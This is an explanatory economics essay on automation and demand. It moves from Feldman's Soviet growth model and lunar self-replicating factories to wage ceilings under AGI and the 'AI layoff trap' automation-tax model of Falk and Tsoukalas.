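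In 1928 Grigory Feldman, an engineer who worked for the Soviet state planning commission, published a model of how fast such an economy could grow. The economist Evsey Domar brought it to the attention of Western readers in 1957. Feldman divided the economy, much as Marx had, into a sector that makes capital goods and a sector that makes consumer goods. In a simplified version, each unit of capital $K_1$ in the capital-goods sector yields $a$ units of new capital goods a year. Planners put a share $m$ of these back into the same sector and send the rest to the consumer sector. The yearly growth of the capital-goods sector is then:

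$$\Delta K_1 = m \times a K_1$$

The sector therefore grows at the rate $m$ times $a$. With $a = 0.3$, capital of 100 yields 30 new capital goods a year. If $m = 0.5$, 15 of them stay in the sector and it grows by 15 per cent. If $m = 0.8$, 24 stay and it grows by 24 per cent.

To see what this does to consumption, suppose the economy starts with 20 units of capital making capital goods and 80 making consumer goods. Capital is equally productive in both sectors and never wears out, and there are always enough workers.

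| | Consumer goods, m = 0.5 | Consumer goods, m = 0.8 | New capital goods, m = 0.5 | New capital goods, m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| After 10 years | 42 | 35 | 24 | 52 |
| After 20 years | 116 | 133 | 98 | 443 |

Under the higher $m$, people get fewer consumer goods than under the lower $m$ for the first seventeen years, and more after that. The share of consumer goods in output falls from 80 per cent to 41 per cent after ten years, compared with 64 per cent under the lower $m$. In the long run the share approaches $1 - m$, which is 20 per cent for the higher $m$ and 50 per cent for the lower.

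Planners can also change course. If they kept $m$ at 0.8 for ten years and then sent every new capital good to the consumer sector, output of consumer goods would jump from 35 to 51 in one year. An economy that had kept $m$ at 0.5 throughout would have reached only 46 by then. Using machines to build more machines for a time can therefore be a sensible way to produce more consumer goods, as long as planners eventually direct new machines to the consumer sector.

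Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron correspond to $m = 1$, so the capital-goods sector grows by 30 per cent a year and output of consumer goods stays at 24 for ever. Feldman's equation gives planners no reason to lower $m$. In a market economy, consumers influence the choice of $m$ whenever they buy something, but under central planning it depends on what the rulers want and what the population can force them to do.

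### Investment and consumption in the 1930s

The first Soviet five-year plan began in October 1928. Bukharin opposed its pace and warned that nobody could build today's factories with tomorrow's bricks. He lost his positions the following year, and Stalin's government shot him in 1938.

The American economist Abram Bergson produced the standard reconstruction of Soviet national income. In 1937 prices, he put household consumption at about 80 per cent of national product in 1928 and about 53 per cent in 1937. Over the same years, investment's share doubled from roughly 13 to 26 per cent, and the government spent much more on defence and public services. Few peacetime economies have moved so much of their output away from households so quickly. The measured size of the shift depends on which year's prices an economist uses, because machines were much more expensive relative to food in 1928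 than in 1937.

A falling share of consumption in output need not mean that people consume less. If output per head rises by half while the share drops from 80 to 53 per cent, consumption per head hardly changes. That is close to what Bergson found for 1937. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen argued that Bergson had been too pessimistic. Allen estimated that consumption per head rose by about a fifth between 1928 and the late 1930s, mostly among people in the cities, including peasants who had moved there. He also ran simulations with a model developed from Feldman's, and concluded that investment in heavy industry had raised consumption within the decade and that forcing peasants onto collective farms had added little to growth.

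The harvest of 1937 was unusually good, and averages for the end of the decade leave out the famine of 1932 and 1933, which followed collectivisation and the state's seizures of grain and killed more than five million people. The government had exported about five million tonnes of grain in each of 1930 and 1931, largely to pay for foreign machinery, and it continued to export smaller amounts during the famine. Tugan-Baranovsky had placed the workers' wheat in the same category as the boiler's coal, and the Soviet state was in effect exchanging wheat for machines.

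The Soviet case supports Tugan-Baranovsky on the question of customers. Heavy industry grew very quickly while households bought a shrinking share of output. Factories did not run short of orders, because the state placed them and no private owner had to be confident about future sales. Shops usually had too few goods rather than too few buyers. The purpose that Luxemburg could not find was partly military. By 1940 the government was preparing for war, and a growing share of the steel went into weapons.

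The Soviet economy did not come close to doing without workers. The number of people in paid employment rose from about 11 million in 1928 to about 27 million in 1937. Planners had expected nearly 16 million by the end of the first plan, but the number reached nearly 23 million. Soviet industry hired enormous numbers of peasants to build machines, so the wage bill grew and the state had to feed its new workers, though it fed them badly.

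This need for labour gave ordinary people very little political influence. The government controlled the unions and suppressed strikes. Workers could still quit, and they did so often. Annual turnover in Soviet industry was about 150 per cent in 1930, less than half the rate at Ford in 1913 but still enough to disrupt production. Ford had responded by doubling pay. The Soviet government offered better rations and housing to workers who stayed, and in 1940 it made quitting without permission a crime.

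China has an even lower consumption share today. Household consumption has recently accounted for around 40 per cent of GDP, compared with 68 per cent in the United States, and investment for about 40 per cent. These figures are only roughly comparable with Bergson's, and consumption per person in China has risen many times over since 1980 because output has grown so fast. Much of China's investment has gone into apartments, roads and railways for people to use, rather than into machines for building more machines. When apartment buyers became scarce after 2021, construction slumped and large developers failed, much as Bukharin would have predicted. Foreign customers also buy much of what Chinese households do not, and China's trade surplus in goods was close to $1 trillion in 2024. More than 700 million people work in China, so its low consumption share reflects their small share of national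 income and their high saving rather than a lack of work.

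## Factories without workers and machines that build machines

Bukharin objected to the idea of an economy with one worker because people would still have to dig the coal for the machines. Similarly, a modern factory with nobody on the floor may still need people to make its chips, run its power station and mend its roof. Engineers measure this dependence by closure, the share of a production system's parts, materials, energy and control that the system can supply itself.

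The best-known study of closure concerned a factory on the Moon, where human workers would be extremely expensive. A team worked on the idea at the University of Santa Clara in California in the summer of 1980, and their proposal appeared in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). They wanted to land a 100-ton "seed" factory, very roughly what four Apollo missions could carry. Its robots would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, and use them to expand the factory.

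The seed would make its own weight in machinery each working year. Freitas and Zachary (1981) counted a working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the lunar night. They calculated that if every machine helped to build the next one, the factory could produce about 4 billion tons a year after 18 working years, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. If each factory built only a copy of itself, so that the number of factories doubled every working year, output by then would be about 13 million tons.

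### Matter, energy and information

A system has matter closure if it can make all its parts from raw materials, energy closure if it can power all the work, and information closure if it can control every step. A lunar factory that people operated by radio from Earth could copy itself physically but would lack information closure. A self-copying system must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

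Adding a machine to make a missing part can create a need for other new parts. If the factory cannot make ball bearings, for example, it needs a bearing machine, which has parts of its own. The NASA team reasoned that the list of parts is finite only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. Starting from 1,000 parts, an average of 0.5 gives a total of 2,000, while an average of 0.9 gives 10,000.

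*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites the whole of American manufacturing as proof that full closure of matter and energy is possible, since the country's factories can make all the machines they use. However, people supply much of the control, and the NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

The last few per cent are the hardest because some ingredients are rare. Lunar soil is about 13 per cent iron but contains only 14 parts per million of copper. Suppose a machine is half iron and 1 per cent copper, and the factory recovers 93 per cent of each metal, as the team assumed. For each kilogram of machine, the factory must process about 4 kilograms of soil to get the iron and about 750 kilograms to get the copper.

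The team estimated how much soil a factory would need for each kilogram of product:

| What the factory makes | Chemical elements needed | Soil for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| A lunar factory designed for the purpose | 18 | 45 kg |
| The average mix of minerals people use, without fuels | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The mix that American industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for 90 per cent closure. The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to send the last 5 or 10 per cent from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

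On Earth, human labour can play the same role as these vitamins. A system that is 95 per cent closed still stops without the other 5 per cent, so the people who supply that 5 per cent could have a great deal of bargaining power, like the small groups who could hold up Ford's assembly line. They lose that power if owners can easily replace them or stockpile what they supply.

The team thought it highly unlikely that people would soon disappear from industry on Earth, because some tasks would prove harder to automate than expected and owners would automate only as far as it was profitable. The case for a fully autonomous factory was strongest in places with no workers nearby, such as the Moon.

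### Plants that run almost unattended

Factories with very few workers are much older than current AI. In the 1970s the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand had a group of six computer-controlled machine tools that could make about 500 different parts, mainly for hoists and winches. According to Freitas and Zachary, three operators and a supervisor ran it on each 12-hour shift. The same output by manual methods would have taken about 30 operators.

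In 1980 Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and controls for machine tools, announced a plant near Mount Fuji where robots would make other robots. It expected to produce goods worth $70 million in the first year with 100 staff, and $300 million five years later with 200, less than a tenth of the usual number. A Japanese government study in the 1970s had projected an even larger cut in staff, with a crew of 10 replacing about 750 workers.

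Fanuc made substantial progress towards fulfilling these forecasts. In the early 2000s one of its executives said that its robots were building about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The company still employs around 10,000 people, many of whom design, sell, install and repair the machines.

John Markoff of The New York Times reported in 2012 that a Philips factory in the Netherlands made electric shavers with 128 robot arms and several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth of the number of workers at a sister plant in China. Chinese plants have since automated too. Xiaomi opened a smartphone factory in Beijing in 2024 with a stated capacity of 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. The company says the lines can run day and night without production workers, while engineers maintain and improve them.

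A plant can be almost fully automatic and still be far from closure. Xiaomi's factory assembles phones from screens, batteries and chips supplied by other companies, and construction workers built the factory. Sales per worker can therefore be misleading, because the price of each phone also covers work done by people at dozens of suppliers. Closure across the whole economy would require those suppliers, and the mines and power stations that supply them, to automate as well.

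Most factory robots do one job in a fixed place. People deal with whatever varies, such as a jammed feeder or a badly packed delivery, so replacing them requires robots that can switch between tasks. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its human-shaped robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in South Carolina. They ran for about 1,250 hours, less than a full-time employee works in a year. This was real production, but ordinary robots have done this kind of repetitive task for decades, so it is weak evidence that human-shaped robots could maintain a factory.

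Robots that make robots could also make automation cheaper. Freitas and Zachary expected a spiral in which cheaper robots would be worth using for more tasks, and the higher demand would lead to further automation and even cheaper robots. If this continues long enough, people will be cheaper than robots for fewer and fewer tasks.

### When machines can do every task

In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding people soon stops helping much. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example that a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. Under a common textbook formula, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about a quarter.

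If machines could do every task, each new machine would in effect bring its own hands, and twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Output $Y$ would be proportional to capital $K$:

$$Y = AK$$

Here $A$ is the yearly output of each unit of capital. If owners reinvest a share $s$ of output and a fraction $d$ of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate:

$$g = sA - d$$

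An imaginary island has $5 million of machines, with $A = 0.5$, $s = 0.4$ and $d = 0.1$. In the first year the machines produce $2.5 million of goods. The owners consume $1.5 million and put $1 million into new machines, while $0.5 million of old ones wear out. Capital grows by $0.5 million, or 10 per cent, and at that rate doubles about every seven years. If the owners reinvested 80 per cent of output, capital would grow by 30 per cent a year and double in less than three years. The lunar factory is an extreme case with $A = 1$, everything reinvested and no wear, so it grows by 100 per cent a year.

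Nobody on the island needs a job, and the owners are the only customers. Growth depends on how much they save.

No present economy works like this. Trammell and Patel point out that if a shortage of workers did not limit the growth of capital today, better technology would permanently raise the growth rate. The richest economies have instead grown fairly steadily for centuries. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

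The formula also treats output as a single good, but machines make particular products, as Bukharin objected. Owners can switch products more easily than they can find more land, ore or energy. If these run short, $A$ falls and growth slows.

### The ceiling on wages

Suppose 100 people also live on the island, and each can do the work of one $50,000 machine. The machine produces $25,000 of goods a year, so it costs $25,000 a year to rent, and an employer will not pay a person more than that. Assume everyone has a job paying $25,000 a year and spends all of it, and the owners keep reinvesting 40 per cent of what the machines produce.

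| Year | Capital | Output of machines | Total wages | Wage per person | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5m | $2.5m | $2.5m | $25,000 | 50% |
| 10 | $13m | $6.5m | $2.5m | $25,000 | 28% |
| 30 | $87m | $43.6m | $2.5m | $25,000 | 5% |
| 50 | $587m | $293m | $2.5m | $25,000 | 0.8% |

Nobody's pay falls, but a general strike would stop half of production at the start and less than 1 per cent after fifty years.

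Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derived the same pattern for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all valuable work with computers and the machines they control. In his model, output eventually grows in step with computing power, and the labour share approaches zero. In the simplest case the wage is:

$$w = Ah$$

Here $h$ is the amount of capital, or computing power, needed to replace one worker. On the island it is $50,000. Technical progress can move the ceiling in either direction. If engineers can do the same job with half the hardware, $h$ and the wage both halve. If they can get more output from all hardware, $A$ and the wage both rise.

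Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But his model contains only people and computing power, so workers who move there need no land, fuel or tools. He accepts that the proof fails if workers have to compete with AI owners for scarce resources, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

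Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that wages could fall below the cost of staying alive if production depends on something scarce, such as land, that investment cannot quickly expand. As artificial workers are added, each extra worker can produce less, which pushes wages down. A farmer in the zone without AI might lose the land to someone who can earn more by covering it with solar panels. Landowners could do very well while people with only their work to sell became destitute.

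Restrepo's guarantee also takes wages in an economy without computers as its baseline. Wages can rise far above that level while people still do the tasks that limit production, then drop once machines can do those tasks too. He expects a gradual change if computing power is the main constraint, because owners will use it first where it is worth most. If the main constraint is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can cut pay suddenly.

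According to Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines eventually do everything people can. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the automation of cognitive work up to 2030, so the people it displaces can still look for other jobs. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

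### Comparative advantage

Many economists reply that people will always have some useful work, even if machines are better at everything. They rely on the principle of comparative advantage, which Ricardo used to explain trade between countries.

Suppose a robot can either assemble 20 phones or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can assemble 1 phone or clean 5 rooms. The robot gives up two phones for every room it cleans, but the person gives up only a fifth of a phone. It therefore makes sense for the robot to assemble phones and the person to clean.

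The argument is correct, but the wage may be too low to live on. If the robot costs $1 an hour to rent, it can clean a room for 10 cents. A person who cleans five rooms an hour can then earn at most 50 cents an hour, or $5 in a ten-hour day. If food and shelter cost $10 a day, the person cannot survive on this work, even though it frees the robot to make more phones.

The result depends on how many robots there are. When they are scarce, an hour of robot time is expensive, so human work that saves robot time is valuable, which protects workers' pay. Machines that build machines remove this protection, because owners can keep adding robots until the rent just covers the cost of building and running one, including a normal return. Employing people also has costs besides wages. If instructing and supervising a cleaner costs 60 cents an hour and the cleaner saves only 50 cents of robot time,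 hiring the cleaner loses money even at a wage of zero.

Restrepo explains why machines would end up doing some of every essential task, with none left entirely to people. The number of people is roughly fixed while the number of machines keeps growing, so any essential task that only people did would hold back everything else. The cost of using machines for a task then limits what people can earn from it. He compares this to trade between a large country and a small one, in which the large country makes both goods and its costs set their relative prices.

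Horses also had a comparative advantage, since a horse could still save a farmer some tractor time, but the time saved was seldom worth the cost of its feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people can own machines and vote, so those who lose a living wage could still have an income.

### Work that buyers want a person to do

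The wage ceiling assumes that buyers do not mind whether a person or a machine does the work. Sometimes they do. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference for people could in principle keep the labour share high. He describes consumers whose satisfaction $u$ comes from machine-made goods $K$ and human services $L$, such as concerts:

$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

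Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services at most 1. But each person has only so many hours to work, so labour, $L$, stays at 1 per person while capital, $K$, can grow without limit. As people get closer to having all the machine-made goods they could want, the price of those goods falls faster than their quantity rises.

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
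|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Most people would then earn their living by performing for one another, and they would have plenty of money to spend on what the machines made.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero, mainly because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because rivals developed many alternatives. AI could invent new products as well as make them.

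Human services also take up the buyer's time. People who spend an evening at a concert give up machine-made entertainment, and if that entertainment becomes good enough, they may turn down even a free concert. Spending could grow instead on things like weapons, which governments may want more of whenever their rivals have more, or natural beaches, which nobody can mass-produce.

Chess is a good counterexample, since people pay more to watch human players than computer programs, even though the programs are far stronger. But this kind of work is currently a very small part of the economy. According to Forethought, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6 per cent. Much of the money might also go to a few stars.

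Restrepo is more optimistic about jobs of this kind but less so about their pay. He thinks people may keep doing hospitality, live performance and much other work that is not essential to growth, because computing power will be more valuable elsewhere. He still expects their wages to be capped, since he assumes that enough computing power can make up for any missing human touch. His example is an AI therapist with the skill of a team of the world's best, available at any hour. The assumption is reasonable for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much less so for a football match.

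Even a high labour share of this sort would not give people the bargaining power they had in factories. In Trammell's model, machines multiply without human help, and people provide only part of what the owners consume. If every musician went on strike, the owners would lose their concerts, but their machines would keep building more machines.

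## The AI Layoff Trap: firms that lay off one another's customers

On the imaginary island, the owners of the machines were also the only customers, but most firms today sell largely to people who work for somebody else. When a bank replaces its call-centre staff with AI, it saves all their wages, but most of the spending that disappears would have gone to other businesses. The sales that one firm's layoffs take from other firms are called a demand externality.

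In March 2026, Brett Hemenway Falk, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University published a model of the problem, which they called the AI layoff trap. Theirs is a working paper, although Enterprise DNA described it as peer-reviewed. According to Boston University's *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”*, its main result is that firms would keep cutting jobs even if they knew that the lost pay was reducing the demand they all depend on. These firms face much the same conflict as the hundred employers who each wanted the others to pay well, except that they are choosing how many people to replace rather than how much to pay.

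### The cost of one more layoff

In the model, $N$ identical firms each have the same number of tasks, and at first a person does every task. A person costs the wage $w$ and AI costs $c$, so automating a task saves $s = w - c$. A laid-off worker recovers a fraction $\eta$ of the lost wage from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a share $\lambda$ of their income on what these firms make, and the rest goes elsewhere. Each automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by:

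$$\ell = \lambda(1 - \eta)w$$

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their pay. Automating a task saves the firm 0.7. The worker loses 0.7 and would have spent half of it on the firms' products, so combined sales fall by 0.35.

Firms also pay to fit AI into their work, and each additional task costs more to automate than the last. Falk and Tsoukalas assume that a firm automating a share $\alpha$ of its tasks pays an integration cost of $k\alpha^2/2$ for each task it started with. Automating one more task then costs about $k\alpha$.

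All the firms share total sales equally, so a firm that automates a task loses only $\ell/N$ of its own sales. It keeps automating until the integration cost of the next step uses up what it gains, which happens when $k\alpha = s - \ell/N$. Each firm therefore chooses:

$$\alpha_{\text{firm}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}$$

If the firms decided together and wanted the highest total profit, they would count the whole loss of sales:

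$$\alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

With $k = 1$, the example gives these results:

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per original worker | Average income of workers (1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or any number acting together | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.022 | 0.56 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

When there are very many firms, automation saves 0.245 per original worker after subtracting lost sales, but integration costs the same amount. The owners therefore gain nothing, while the workers lose almost half their income.

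The trap is worse when automating a task saves less than the firms together lose in sales. Suppose there are five firms and no integration costs. Automating a task saves the firm that does it 0.3 but reduces combined sales by 0.6, or 0.12 for each firm. The table shows how one firm's profit per task changes depending on what the other four do.

| | The other four keep their workers | The other four automate |
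|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its workers | 0 | −0.48 |
| This firm automates | +0.18 | −0.30 |

Automating leaves the firm 0.18 better off in both columns, so all five do it and each loses 0.30. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring a firm that the others won't automate does not help, because it gains by automating even if it completely trusts them. Reassurance can sometimes end a panic in which each firm cuts back only because it expects the others to.

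An agreement among most of the firms helps only a little. In the original example, if four of the five firms maximised their joint profit, they would automate 42 per cent of their tasks while the fifth still automated 63 per cent. Each member would also gain by cheating. Firms cannot easily check how much of a rival's work AI does, and a rival that has already rebuilt its business around AI will not undo the change even if others threaten to retaliate.

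### More competition and better AI

A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales and stops automating at 35 per cent. As the number of firms grows, each bears less of the loss it causes, so the gap between what firms choose and what would be best for them jointly widens. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst over-automation in industries with many competitors and very capable AI, and they suggest looking for it in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. A technology that cuts costs should ordinarily raise profits, so falling profits during mass layoffs would be the clearest evidence for their theory. They accept that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough for such a test.

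If AI becomes cheaper and $c$ falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the rate that firms choose and the jointly best rate both rise by ten percentage points, so the gap between them stays the same. AI that produces more per task widens the gap, because a firm that automates more than its rivals then makes more goods than they do and takes some of their sales. Suppose AI produces 10 per cent more per task than a person, and the firms' sales were initially 1.5 times their wage bill. Five firms would now automate 72 per cent of their tasks instead of 63. They all expand equally, so none gains market share, and each earns slightly less than if nobody had automated. The jointly best rate is still 35 per cent, because total spending depends on what customers earn, not on how much the firms produce.

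As laid-off people compete for jobs, the wage drops towards the cost of AI and firms have less reason to automate, but workers' spending still falls. In the example, if the wage fell to 0.4, five firms would automate only about 7 per cent of their tasks. Nearly everyone would then be working, but for 60 per cent less.

### Why Falk and Tsoukalas favour an automation tax

An automation tax is a charge on each task or job that a firm transfers from people to machines. Falk and Tsoukalas set it equal to the loss that a firm imposes on the others:

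$$\tau = \ell\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With five firms, each firm already bears 0.07 of the 0.35 in sales lost per automated task, so the tax is the remaining 0.28. A firm's gain from automating its first task falls from 0.63 to 0.35, and it stops automating at 35 per cent, the rate that is best for the firms as a group. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, and the usual example is a tax on pollution.

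A tax on profits would not have this effect. If the government takes a quarter of all profits, the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. The same reasoning applies to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The payment raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates, and a laid-off worker still loses the whole wage. Falk and Tsoukalas think a basic income would be useful alongside the automation tax because it would protect living standards, but say it could slightly worsen the trap if higher sales attracted more firms into the market.

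Retraining helps because people who find good new jobs keep spending. With five firms, the gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to 16 if laid-off workers recovered 60 per cent of their pay instead of 30. It would close if they recovered all their pay. If their new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation.

Optimists about AI expect something like this last case. *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay by David George of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested billions in AI companies. George argues that the amount of work to do isn't fixed, and gives the spreadsheet as an example. By his count, America lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that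 displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Both accounts can be true, since the new analysts need not be former bookkeepers. Who gets the new jobs hardly matters for sales, because an analyst's salary buys as much as a bookkeeper's. Displaced workers' losses therefore show that automation can hurt people badly, but they don't establish that total spending falls.

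Even if the five firms gave their workers all of their profits, the gap would only shrink from 28 points to 23, because workers spend half of the money elsewhere. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because its workers would spend 50 cents of each dollar on the products of all five firms, and only 10 cents would come back to the firm that gave it.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objected in Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that Falk and Tsoukalas had defined basic income as a constant and then found that it changed nothing. He argued that people with a secure income can afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a better job, all of which would raise $\eta$. This is possible, and Falk and Tsoukalas had warned against applying their result to every kind of basic income. But a basic income could also lower $\eta$ if some people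 chose to work less.

Santens's stronger point is that the harm comes from tying income to jobs, as the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution also argued in 1964. He wants machines to take over work as fast as they safely can and taxes on the proceeds to pay for the basic income, so in his view a tax that slows automation is partly a waste.

The tax's effect on firms also depends on who receives the revenue. In the example with five firms, the tax raises 0.098 per original worker. If the government returned all of this to the firms as a fixed payment, they would earn the full 0.061. Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the money on displaced workers. If the government divided it among all workers, the firms would get half of it back in sales and end up with a gain of 0.012, less than the 0.022 they earned in the trap. The firms would need to receive at least a fifth of the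 revenue to be no worse off than without the tax. Owners might therefore oppose the tax even if they accepted the theory.

A tax authority would also have to know which tasks AI had taken over. Payroll and purchasing records would help with existing companies, but a new company that uses AI from the start has no former employees to count. Bill Gates has proposed a "token tax" on the computing that AI uses, both to slow automation and to pay for retraining, according to the University of Maryland (2026). Computing is easier to measure than lost jobs. But the tax would also fall on a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses, while a firm that replaced a hundred clerks with a small, efficient program would pay very little.

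If only one country taxed automation, firms might automate abroad instead. Ricardo similarly warned about driving capital out of the country. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or border charges like those some governments use for carbon.

### When the trap disappears

According to Suan Dusit University's *Paper Review* (2026), a version of the paper dated 3 June also considers an economy in which AI can do most human work at a much lower cost. Firms would then want full automation, and so would a government that cares about workers. An automation tax would no longer have a purpose, and the priority would become a basic income funded from profits.

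The formulas in the original version give a similar result. Suppose AI becomes easier to install, so that $k$ falls while everything else in the five-firm example stays the same.

| Integration cost $k$ | Firms choose | Jointly best for firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 35% | 28 points |
| 0.7 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 0.5 | 100% | 70% | 30 points |
| 0.35 or less | 100% | 100% | None |

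In the last row, the owners would replace every worker even if they could act together, because automating a task saves them 0.7 and loses them only 0.35 in sales. The workers would be left with 30 per cent of their former income, which in this case would have to come mainly from benefits or from jobs outside these firms.

In this trap, owners therefore share an interest in their workers' incomes only while automation is fairly costly. Suan Dusit University notes that a basic income would partly rebuild the firms' customer base. But if it came entirely out of profits, owners would get back only 50 cents in sales for each dollar they paid, so someone would have to make them pay it.

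### Where the money goes

So far, the spending of a laid-off worker disappears and little takes its place. To see why, suppose that workers spend all their income on the firms' products, so $\lambda = 1$, and that laid-off workers recover nothing, so $\eta = 0$. Leave out integration costs as well. Each automated task then saves the firms $w - c$ and costs them $w$ in sales:

$$s - \ell = (w - c) - w = -c$$

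The firms as a group lose exactly $c$, the amount they pay for AI. They used to get their wage payments back as sales, as in Kalecki's identity, but in the model the money they pay AI suppliers never returns. Real suppliers have staff, shareholders and electricity bills. If the suppliers and the people they pay spent all that money on the firms' products, the loss would be zero.

Falk and Tsoukalas considered a related objection, that owners spend their profits. They found that without integration costs, the externality vanishes if owners spend at least a fraction $\ell/s$ of their profits on the firms' products. In the main example this fraction is 0.35 divided by 0.7, or half. At that fraction, each automated task removes 0.35 in spending by workers and adds 0.35 in spending by owners.

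Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners' spending would rescue the economy in practice. The trap does the most harm when lost sales exceed the saving from automation, and owners would then have to spend more than the entire saving to replace those sales, which is impossible. If lost sales are smaller than the saving, owners could in principle replace them, but some automation is already desirable in that case and the damage is less severe. Rich people also tend to spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. Falk and Tsoukalas add that the gap would remain when there are integration costs. With five firms and owners who spend half their profits, it would be 23 points instead of 28.

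However, the remaining gap comes entirely from treating integration costs as money that nobody receives. Some of these costs may be pure disruption, but firms also pay engineers and consultants to install AI. If all the money went to them and they too spent half of it on the firms' products, total sales would not fall. The jointly best rate would rise to 70 per cent, which is the rate the firms would choose and the one that looked like a costly mistake in the first table.

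Falk and Tsoukalas defend their simplifications as conservative. They model a single industry and argue that adding others would make the problem larger, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. This is true of workers' spending, but adding industries would also capture more of the money that leaves the single-industry model. When a chip designer spends her salary or a shareholder buys a new kitchen, some industry makes a sale. Whether the problem grows depends on which effect is larger, so the simplification can't safely be called conservative.

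Falk and Tsoukalas add up the losses of workers and owners but leave out the gain to other buyers from lower prices. In the basic version of their model, AI does each task exactly as well as a person, so firms make and sell as many goods as before, and the price falls when spending falls. If sales were initially 1.5 times the wage bill and five firms automated 63 per cent of their tasks, the price would drop by about 15 per cent. Buyers whose income did not depend on these firms' wages could then buy 17 per cent more with the same money.

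"The AI Layoff Trap" acknowledges that lower prices raise real consumption when AI makes workplaces more productive. In the example where AI produced 10 per cent more per task, workers' money income fell by 51 per cent. Because prices were lower, the amount they bought from the firms fell by less, but it still fell by 36 per cent. The model therefore supports the claim that automation can impoverish workers better than the claim that it must ruin their employers.

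### A slump that depends on the central bank

Falk and Tsoukalas's model also has no central bank, which would normally cut interest rates in response to a serious fall in demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) studied what difference a central bank makes in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a working paper from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. In their model, workers spend everything they earn. Capitalists own all the machines and save a larger share of their income as they get richer, because they enjoy having wealth as well as spending it.

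Machines do a share $J$ of all tasks. Capitalists, who own the machines, receive the same share of output $Y$, and workers receive the rest. By Kalecki's identity, capitalists' income, $JY$, must equal their consumption plus investment.

Suppose that AI raises $J$ from 0.40 to 0.43 and that the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant. Fornaro and Wolf show that capitalists then have no reason to consume or invest more in total, so $JY$ cannot change. Output $Y$ must therefore fall to 0.40/0.43 of its former level. If the central bank instead adjusts the rate to keep everyone employed, output eventually grows by 10 per cent.

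| | Before | Real interest rate held fixed | Full employment, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Capitalists' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |

The same technology produces a slump in one column and a boom in the other. Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump, and they chose the size of the productivity gain for illustration. As in the layoff trap, each firm in their model automates to cut its costs without considering its rivals' sales. But workers bear the whole loss in the slump, and capitalists as a group lose nothing. Capitalists would do even better in the boom, so they have some reason to want one, though much less than the unemployed do.

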